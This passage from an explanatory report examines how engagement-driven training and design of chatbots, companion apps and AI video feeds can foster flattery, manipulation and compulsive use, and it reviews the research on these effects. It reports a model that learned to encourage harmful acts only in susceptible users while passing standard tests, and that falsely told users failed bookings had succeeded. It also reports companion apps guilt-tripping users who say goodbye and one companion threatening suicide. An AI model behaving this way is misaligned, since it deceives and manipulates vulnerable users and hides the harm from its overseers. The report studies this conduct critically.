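The company's stated metrics changed less. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, says the company cares more about whether people accomplish what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It adds that OpenAI also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows the product is useful. Giving up time as a goal removes a reason to drag out conversations. But people may return because a chatbot is useful, because it flatters them or because they depend on it, and a count of visits can't distinguish these reasons. HH reportedly did well on daily return.

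OpenAI released a less validating model, GPT-5, in August. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to internal messages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Manipulating only the users who reward it

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice because so many people saw it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) had already shown in a simulation how training on approval could produce behavior that most users would never see. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model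 on those ratings, then repeated the process with its new replies.

The experiments covered four situations. When simulated users wanted support for drug use, violence or theft, the model learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When users were considering harmful actions, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and when they expressed extreme political opinions, it learned to agree. The simulated users tended to reward the harmful reply in each situation, so the result mainly shows that a few rounds of training can overcome a model's earlier safety training.

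In the more surprising experiment, the researchers made only 2% of users in the therapy conversations likely to reward harmful encouragement, and described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group and give everyone else appropriate advice. With 100 users, encouraging drug use in all of them would please two and displease 98, while encouraging it only in those two could please everyone. The model could also learn to identify such users from other cues when they weren't described as gullible.

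Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. The trained models often scored no worse on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the difference from the original model disappeared. A tester who writes like an ordinary user would not see the changed behavior.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behavior. Adding safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

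The researchers repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. Harmful behavior increased there too, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. The repeats still used simulated users and spelled out their traits for the model. Chatbots often lack such explicit descriptions of real people, though long conversations and stored memories could provide similar cues.

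The GPT-4o update later confirmed that approval from real users can contribute to sycophancy, but it did not show that a model will single out susceptible people. OpenAI's and Meta's accounts of their live tests do not compare vulnerable users with others, and an average across all users could easily hide harm to 2% of them. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the update, so 2% would have been 10 million people. However, the 2% was a setting in the simulation, not an estimate of how many people are susceptible.

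### When users say goodbye

When users say goodbye, they clearly want to stop, so a chatbot's reply is a good place to look for pressure to continue. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested these replies in six companion apps. GPT-4o played a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two people judged whether each reply was manipulative, using 200 replies from each app.

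Replies were manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. A sixth app, Flourish, a well-being app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. The paper's abstract gives 37% as the share for all 1,200 goodbyes, but the share is 31% when Flourish is included.

The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the companion would suffer, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye.

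Many conversations end without a goodbye. One appeared in 23% of recorded conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish. The share rose with the length of the conversation, to more than half in some of the longest, so the tactics would mostly reach the heaviest users.

To measure the effects, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the averages.

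| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic increased engagement. The paper's headline figure is an increase of up to 14 times, though the average message counts imply nearly 16. Time spent rose about sixfold, or by 82 seconds. Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity when the chatbot hinted at having more to say, and to anger across all the tactics, but not to enjoyment or guilt. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

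A further experiment with 1,160 people tested the "one more thing" reply again. Curiosity averaged about 68 out of 100 after this reply and about 51 after a neutral farewell, while people's expectation that continuing would be fun was about 57 in both cases. This is a small but clear example of a tactic making people want more without making them like it more. The tactic worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it did not need an established relationship.

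This finding is not evidence of compulsive use. The researchers told people when to say goodbye, so some may have been happy to continue, and nobody talked to the chatbot on a second day. Measuring effects over weeks requires longer trials.

The "one more thing" reply was the most effective tactic and the only one that did not, on average, make people more inclined to quit than the neutral farewell did. Complaints and cancellations might therefore discourage begging or threats but not this tactic. Limiting it would then depend on companies' own policies or on rules such as the companion chatbot laws some US states have passed.

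The audit can't show where the tactics came from. Training on engagement could produce them without anyone planning it. Under Chai's labeling method, a reply counts as engaging when the user sends two more messages, and people sent an average of 3.6 messages after "one more thing". Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five commercial apps. A model could also learn clingy farewells from romantic fiction, or play a possessive character that another user designed. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so differences between apps may partly reflect which characters are popular on each.

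Interviews suggest that some companions put more pressure on people in long relationships. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were 18 to 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and started unwanted sexual exchanges. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their relationships online, so the interviews can't show how common this behavior is.

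Regular use of an AI companion does not necessarily become a habit. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

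## Feeds of generated video and music

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and watching short AI-generated videos, on September 30, 2025, and closed it on April 26, 2026. Users could describe a scene and get a video with sound, or remix someone else's video. They could also record themselves once and then appear in scenes that they or their friends invented. OpenAI's own model, Sora 2, generated the videos, and the app showed them in a scrolling feed like TikTok's. OpenAI therefore had both the generator and the records of how people responded to its videos, which is most of what a company needs to train a generator on engagement.

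### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) lists doomscrolling, addiction, isolation and "RL-sloptimized feeds" among the company's concerns about the Sora app. The last phrase means feeds of slop that reinforcement learning (RL) has made increasingly hard to leave. OpenAI said it was not optimizing for time spent in the feed and had designed the app to encourage making videos over watching them. The feed favored videos from people the user followed and videos likely to give the user ideas for their own.

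Users could tell the recommender in ordinary language what they wanted to see. The app also periodically asked about their well-being and offered to adjust the feed. By default, it limited how many videos teenagers could see in a day, and parents could lift limits on scrolling. At launch, OpenAI's only plan for earning money from the app was to charge users for making extra videos when demand exceeded its computing capacity. An app funded by advertising, by contrast, earns more when people keep watching.

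The recommender still used engagement data. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists views, likes, comments, remixes and the past performance of an author's posts among the feed's possible signals, along with a user's ChatGPT history unless the user turned that off. A recommender can use views to predict which videos will inspire people without trying to maximize viewing. But a platform can count remixes as easily as minutes watched, so Sora's goal was also a form of engagement. Making videos is more active than scrolling, but someone could also lose sleep doing it.

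In *Sora 2*, a blog post about the launch, Altman wrote that OpenAI would make significant changes to the app if most users, looking back over six months, did not feel that their lives were better for using it. If those changes failed, OpenAI would end the service.

This test comes closer to measuring benefit than counting clicks or visits does. But a majority can be satisfied while a large minority is worse off, and gambling research suggests that serious harm often falls on a minority. The result would also depend on whom OpenAI asked. A survey of current users would miss most people who disliked the app, because they would have left within six months.

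Altman also wrote that OpenAI would help people who truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", as long as they thought the time was well spent. This policy does not specify what the app should do when a person asks for something at midnight and regrets it the next morning, which is the usual pattern in compulsive use.

### How much people used Sora

Sora reached the top of Apple's App Store and passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but interest soon fell. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* gives monthly download estimates from the research firm Appfigures. The blogger Spencer Dailey cites estimates of daily use from the firms Similarweb and Sensor Tower. *Sora Is Gone. Here's What the Numbers Actually Mean* (2026), from the AI video publication RCTV, gives Sensor Tower's retention estimates, which it took from an investor at the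 venture capital firm a16z.

| Measure | Estimate | Research firm |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads in October 2025 | 2.5 million | Appfigures |
| Downloads in November 2025 | 3.2 million | Appfigures |
| Downloads in December 2025 | 2.2 million | Appfigures |
| Downloads in January 2026 | 1.2 million | Appfigures |
| Daily users in December 2025 | 750,000 | Similarweb |
| Average daily use in early December 2025 | 13 minutes (TikTok: 90 minutes) | Sensor Tower |
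| New users still active after 7 days | 2% | Sensor Tower |
| New users still active after 30 days | 1% | Sensor Tower |

The retention estimates do not fit well with Similarweb's estimate of 750,000 daily users. People had downloaded the app about 6.2 million times by the end of November, and 1% of that is 62,000. In December, they downloaded it about 71,000 times a day. Even if some of these new users returned during their first few weeks, the total would be far below 750,000. Similarweb may have counted too many people or included visits to Sora's website, or the true retention rate may have been well above 1%. The fall in downloads is better established than the rate at which people left.

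RCTV concludes that AI video does not create habits because most people rarely need to make a new video. That may explain why people stopped making videos, but not why they stopped watching them. Most people who open TikTok every day post nothing. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the team said that nearly all users made a video on their first day and that 70% made one when they returned. Those who returned were a small and unusually keen group, but they seem to have used Sora largely as a creative tool.

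Sora is therefore a weak test of whether generated video can lead to compulsive viewing. Average use of 13 minutes a day might mean that OpenAI kept its promise not to pursue viewing time, or that the feed was dull. An average also doesn't show whether a few people watched for hours against their intentions.

### Why Sora closed

OpenAI announced Sora's closure on March 24, 2026. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cited growing demand for computing power and said that Sora's researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) adds that Sora used a lot of computing power while all the leading AI companies were short of it. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, software developers could keep using the model until September 24.

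Altman gave the same reason in his first interview after the announcement. "It's all about compute," he told the journalist Laurie Segall, according to iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026). TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* has a longer excerpt, in which he said OpenAI needed to concentrate its computing power on its next models and the agents they would run.

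Some press accounts gave a different explanation. *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end* (Çelebi, 2026) said that OpenAI closed the app to avoid building addictive features that would have made it profitable. Altman's quoted words don't support that. He said that the company had considered putting Sora into ChatGPT and had realized that this would create incentives to make decisions "to win that we just didn't want to make". He was explaining his doubts about that plan, which OpenAI had discussed before the shortage of computing power, and he did not give them as the reason for closing the app.

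The headline of *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) links the two events, with OpenAI ending Sora "for the same reason" that Altman deleted TikTok. While OpenAI was developing Sora, Altman made himself use TikTok to learn how it worked, once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday, and eventually deleted it. However, the article's own summary attributes Sora's closure to its use of too much computing power. Altman's TikTok habit may have influenced the promises OpenAI made at Sora's launch, but it is a poor explanation for closing the app half a year later.

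The six-month satisfaction test can't have prompted the closure either. OpenAI announced the closure six days before the app had been open to the public for six months, so no ordinary user yet had six months of use to look back on.

Cost alone is enough to explain why OpenAI closed Sora. RCTV reports that Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, called the app's economics "completely unsustainable" in October 2025. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, a newsletter article that draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, says that Sora was losing about $1 million a day and that its daily users peaked at about a million, then soon fell to less than half that. If the loss stayed the same as use fell, it came to more than $2 a day for each daily user. RCTV estimates that running costs peaked at $15 million a day and reports $2.1 million in purchases over the app's whole life.

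OpenAI's emphasis on creation probably made its app more expensive to run, because showing an existing video to another person costs very little, while generating a new one takes minutes of heavy computing. An app that persuaded its users to watch more and make less would have been cheaper. Another company that wants to offer a feed of generated video therefore has a financial reason to leave out the emphasis on creation, which OpenAI presented as a protection.

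### Vibes and Meta's plans

Meta also launched a feed of AI-generated video, Vibes, in September 2025. People scroll through short videos in the Meta AI app and can make their own or remix the ones they see. In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) asked whether TikTok's model can work when nearly everyone involved is a bot. Meta can try this across a much larger business than OpenAI can, because it can also put generated videos into Facebook and Instagram, where people already have friends and habits.

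Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has described plans that go beyond a separate feed. He first told investors that AI would add another huge body of content for Meta's recommenders to choose from. On an earnings call in January 2026, quoted in Techyes' *Mark zuckerberg meta earnings q4 2025*, he said that apps currently feel like algorithms that recommend content, but that in the future they would present people with an AI that understands them and can also "generate great personalized content". The earlier plan needs only a recommender and a large supply of generated videos, while the later one has the platform generate videos for particular people.

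Meta has since built more of the technology. *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (July 7, 2026) describes a video generator that also produces sound and an image generator that draws on Instagram for social context. Neither Zuckerberg's remarks nor these abilities show that Meta trains a generator on what people watch.

### AI videos on TikTok

Most people who see generated videos see them in feeds that also carry human work. Kapwing, which sells video editing software, tried to measure how common generated videos are on TikTok. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) describes two separate samples. In one, Kapwing opened a new account and classified 294 of the first 500 videos in its main feed, or 59%, as slop. In the other, it examined 10,742 videos from 20 popular categories. The 59% figure comes from the single new account, though it is sometimes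 attributed to the larger sample.

The 500 videos give a shaky estimate of what new users in general see. TikTok's recommender responds to how long a person stays on each video, so an early pause on a talking cat could bring many more talking cats. This makes the 500 videos closer to one long observation than to 500 independent ones. A better test would use many accounts in different countries, with some set to skip every AI video. Even then, the result would apply only to people who had just joined, since someone who has used TikTok for years may see far fewer or far more AI videos.

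The count also depends on Kapwing's definition of slop, which covers videos with obviously AI-generated visuals and low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voices. The first part includes careful, original animation if viewers can tell that AI made it, but excludes realistic fakes. The percentage therefore measures visible use of AI better than it measures poor quality. Kapwing also sells video software and benefits from the attention that a striking figure about online video brings. This doesn't show that the count is wrong, but an independent team should repeat it.

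The comparison with YouTube is more informative because Kapwing studied both platforms. TikTok's rate was about three times YouTube's, which implies a YouTube rate of roughly one video in five. If Kapwing used the same procedure on both, errors in its definition should affect both figures, so the two platforms probably do differ in what they show new users.

Children's videos had the highest share of slop of the 20 categories, at 57%. This is a share of the videos supplied, so young children may spend more or less than 57% of their viewing time on slop. The figure also doesn't measure harm. To learn whether generated videos affect sleep, attention or language, researchers would have to follow children over time, comparing those who watch generated videos with those who watch similar videos made by people. They would also need to separate the effect of AI from that of fast cuts and endless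 autoplay, which human-made videos can have too.

### AI music on Deezer

The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks made up only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, meaning someone faked the listening, typically with bots, to collect royalties.

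If fraud continued at that rate, AI tracks would account for 10 to 30 of every 1,000 streams, of which as few as 1.5 to 4.5 would come from real listeners. The large number of uploads would then be due more to people trying to collect royalties than to audience demand.

Listeners may not be rejecting AI music, however. Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so people mostly have to find them on their own. New uploads also compete with decades of existing songs, and most new songs by human musicians attract few listeners as well. A fair comparison would require recommending human and AI tracks uploaded on the same day equally often and counting how many people played them to the end.

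Kapwing's and Deezer's figures differ partly because TikTok's recommender showed AI videos to a new user who had not asked for them, while Deezer excludes AI music from its recommendations. They also differ because uploads measure what people make, a feed measures what a recommender shows, and streams measure what gets played.

### Creators chasing views and platforms tuning generators

Creators can optimize AI videos for engagement using ordinary tools, even if the platform has not trained a generator to do so. Suppose someone uses a video generator to make 100 clips, uploads them all and finds that one about a rescued kitten gets a million views. The next day, the creator makes 100 clips about rescued kittens. The recommender and its audience have selected the most popular of many candidates, as a reward model might, but the generator has not changed. A large share of AI videos in a feed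 therefore does not mean that the platform has trained a generator on engagement.

Fast generation strengthens this kind of selection, because a creator who once had time to film ten clips can now try a hundred. Thousands of creators who do the same and copy one another's successes can test far more ideas than any of them could alone.

A platform that tunes the generator can optimize for engagement more than individual creators can. A creator usually sees only how their own videos performed, while the platform has everyone's responses, including the second each viewer stopped watching. Creators also have to discover what works and ask for it, but a tuned generator could add a more suspenseful opening to a video even when the user asked only for a birthday greeting. The tuning would affect everyone who used the tool, including people with no interest in gaining an audience.

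Direct evidence that platforms tune generative systems comes from advertising, where Meta trained a text model on clicks, and ByteDance and Kuaishou trained the systems that plan video ads. For entertainment feeds, the evidence so far shows people filling them with generated material. The counts from TikTok and Deezer measure how much of this material there is, not why people make it, though views and royalties are plausible motives. In its account of the Sora feed, OpenAI says it uses engagement signals to rank videos but does not mention using them to train Sora 2. Outsiders would have trouble detecting such training from the videos alone.

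### Video made for each viewer

A feed that generated each video as the viewer reached it would have to produce video at least as fast as people watch it. Sora was far too slow, taking minutes to make a clip of up to 25 seconds. Other models are already fast enough for some kinds of video. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene at 24 frames per second while a user moves through it.

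For a mass-market feed, cost is a bigger obstacle than speed. According to RCTV, OpenAI charged $4 for ten extra videos in the Sora app. At that price, an hour of new 10-second videos for one viewer would require 360 videos and cost $144, whereas a single video watched by 10,000 people would cost 0.004 cents per viewer. Prices are falling quickly. RCTV reports that a newer Luma model was four times as fast as before and cost a third as much per second. The same cut to Sora's price would lower the hourly cost to $48, still far more than a free app could expect to earn from an hour of one person's viewing.

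Platforms can personalize video without generating it in real time. An entertainment feed could queue new videos and generate them overnight, much as Kuaishou's advertising system queues its ads. It could also make one video for 10,000 people with similar tastes, which would lower the cost per viewer, or generate only the parts that most affect attention, such as the first two seconds or the narrator's voice, and reuse the rest.

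## A four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots

A companion app can keep someone chatting for an extra minute by hinting at "one more thing", but compulsive use develops over weeks or months. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who talk to a friendly chatbot every weekday come to want it more while liking it less. The researchers randomly assigned people to versions of the chatbot that differed in friendliness, so they could measure the effects of friendliness itself.

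### Setting a chatbot's warmth

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations to push the model's replies in a chosen direction. A multiplier, λ, sets the strength:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

If an activation is 1.0 and the matching number in the vector is 0.2, the result is 1.2 at λ = +1, 1.1 at λ = +0.5 and 0.8 at λ = −1. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual.

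Kirk and colleagues made their vector for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking replies included jokes, expressions of feeling, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user, while the others were formal and impersonal. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the other reply more likely.

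An instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can override it. When simulated users asked for a different style midway through a conversation, the warmth of models that relied on instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, compared with less than 0.25 for Llama with a strong steering vector. In a preliminary test with 297 people, warmth ratings rose steadily with λ, and the replies stayed coherent.

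The vector also changed how readily the model agreed with people. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of a warm manner from the effects of flattery.

### The design

The main trial recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 of them reached the final session. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. They also randomized whether people discussed personal topics or UK politics, and whether the chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations.

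In a second trial, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single session and were surveyed again about a month later. People were not randomly assigned to the two trials, so differences between the trials are weaker evidence than differences within each one.

Most of the results compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones and leave out the ordinary model at λ = 0. A company that made its existing chatbot warmer might therefore see smaller effects than those in the trial.

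### Liking, sadness and the wish for more

The table compares the warm and cold versions over the month. Participants gave all ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm versions minus cold versions (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
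| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or only about 3 points out of 100 over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people getting used to the cold chatbots.

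Participants' sadness at the end of each week rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot for good. Their feeling of being understood declined, also faster with the warmer versions.

Kirk and colleagues use this sadness to measure wanting, but it is a rough measure, because people can be sad that a pleasant routine is ending without craving more of it. The question about future companionship comes closer to measuring wanting. Warmth had no significant effect on answers to that question in the single-session trial, which suggests that the effect takes repeated use to develop.

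Engagingness, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at λ = +0.5 and were lower at λ = +1, which suggests that warmth increases a chatbot's appeal only up to a point. The trial tested only five values of λ, so it can't locate that point precisely. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their chatbot at λ = +0.28. Ordinary chatbots may therefore already be fairly close to the warmth that people find most appealing.

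### Goodbyes and individual patterns

After the last session, participants learned that the servers would shut down. They could say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the single-session trial, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye there.

People who said goodbye also reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than people who didn't (65.6 points compared with 35.9). But the share of people who said goodbye did not differ significantly between the warm and cold versions, partly because many said goodbye even to the coldest chatbot. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. Some people probably said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity.

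Kirk and colleagues then found that liking fell while sadness rose in 23.0% of participants, a pattern they called a signal of dependency forming. Both measures rose in another 45.2%. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so even slight changes count.

The pattern was also common among people who talked to cold chatbots. The paper estimates one extra case for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. That estimate and the reported odds ratio of 1.28 imply rates of about 25% with warm chatbots and 21% with cold ones. The rate was about 27% for personal conversations with a warm chatbot and 18% for political conversations with a cold one. The 23% is not an estimate of how many people became dependent.

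### Effects on health

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into two scores, for emotional and social health. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals make a large average effect in either direction unlikely, though some people may have benefited and others been harmed.

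The warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly lower emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than people in the single-session trial, so the personal conversations may simply have failed to help.

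Two other trials also found little benefit. Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gives the health results of the three-week trial that compared Replika, an AI companion, with word games such as Wordle. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial there with 296 new students. Those who texted another student became less lonely, while a supportive chatbot worked no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

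### How far the trial supports a claim about compulsive use

Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing each week, so people's continued participation is not evidence that they wanted to talk to the chatbots. Some may also have been sad to lose the income. But the pay was the same for everyone, so it can't easily explain why people with warm chatbots were sadder than people with cold ones.

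The fixed schedule is a bigger limitation because participants had little chance to use the chatbot compulsively in sessions of five to ten minutes. The trial did not record whether anyone lost sleep, neglected work or tried to stop and failed. It also relied on participants' predictions of whether they would seek AI companionship, without checking whether they later did.

Four weeks later, Guingrich and Graziano asked roughly 130 participants whether they had continued the activity. Based on the answers, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that word games were more habit-forming than the companion. This counts against the idea that any companion chatbot will hook an average adult in three weeks. It doesn't settle whether people can keep wanting something after they stop liking it, since they may keep playing Wordle because they still enjoy it. During the first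 two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support than the word-game group, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

Kirk and colleagues steered their model toward relationships rather than training it on engagement. Their trial shows how warmth affects people, but a company that trained for retention might end up with a different mix of traits. The results still suggest how such training could go wrong. Ratings from a first conversation would overstate the warm versions' lasting advantage in engagingness almost threefold. A one-week A/B test would also miss most of the decline, because at the trial's average rate of change, the gap would still be more than 9 points after five sessions. People still found the warm versions more engaging after 20 sessions, so a longer test of engagingness alone would not have favored the cold ones.

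### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and let them choose how much longer to talk. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which includes compulsive use.

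The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for time spent. But the assigned mode affected how long people used the chatbot, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. So comparing people who spent equal time could match unusually keen text users with less interested voice users. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

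People who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more dependent, with more problematic use and less contact with other people, even after adjusting for their earlier scores. Because the extra time was their choice, it could be a cause or a result of these problems. For example, a lonely week may lead someone to talk to the chatbot more. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), an analysis of companion users' own accounts, quotes a participant who felt sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be no one else.

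The trial had no group that avoided chatbots, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all made people better or worse off. There was also little heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. After the first week, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

To find heavier users, the same team used automatic classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed 4,076 people (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). Of those surveyed, 1,743 were "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day. The rest came from a random sample of voice users.

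A small number of people had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Only a minority of heavy users and of other users considered ChatGPT a friend, but heavy users were slightly more likely to do so and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. These results are a good reason to study heavy users separately, but they don't show how common dependence is, because the survey deliberately included many heavy users and only covered people who chose to answer a pop-up.

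Kirk and colleagues have a better estimate of how many people use AI for emotional reasons. Before their main trial, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. These figures don't measure compulsive use.

### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people for much longer than any of the trials did. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and confide in them more at the second survey.

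The evidence that sustained AI companionship precedes lower well-being is weak, although the paper's subtitle says that it "predicts" it. Use at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. The association was indirect, through use at the second survey, which Zhang and colleagues measured at the same time as well-being. It was also small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of earlier use.

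People who used the chatbots more spent less time with others in person, and this difference accounted for much of the link between chatbot use and well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human contact. But they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so people may have turned to chatbots after losing touch with friends.

Only 37% of the original participants returned, mostly because many of the others had left the recruitment platform. Heavy users were less likely to return, and people with low well-being were more likely to. The researchers corrected statistically for these differences, but the correction can't account for unmeasured reasons people did or didn't return. Of the 439 who returned, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using Character.AI, though it's unclear from the survey how many of the others wanted to stop.

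### Accounts of addiction on Reddit

Some of the clearest descriptions of compulsive use come from people who sought help or advice online. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots, and identified three types of addiction.

| Proposed type | Entries | Typical behavior |
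|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Becoming absorbed in invented worlds and characters |
| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | Treating a chatbot as a partner, friend or therapist |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Asking questions compulsively |

The other 110 entries did not clearly fit one type. Roleplay was the largest group, although most research on chatbot dependence concerns companionship. Among the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 109 described being preoccupied with the chatbot, 63 described conflict with work, school or other parts of life, and 45 described relapse. One person had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and still could not stop. Another kept reinstalling a chatbot app and felt stressed whenever they did anything else.

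These accounts fit the definition of compulsive use much better than a weekly rating of sadness does. They can't show how common compulsive use is, because Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked" and kept only people who reported a problem. The collection would be the same however many contented users there were.

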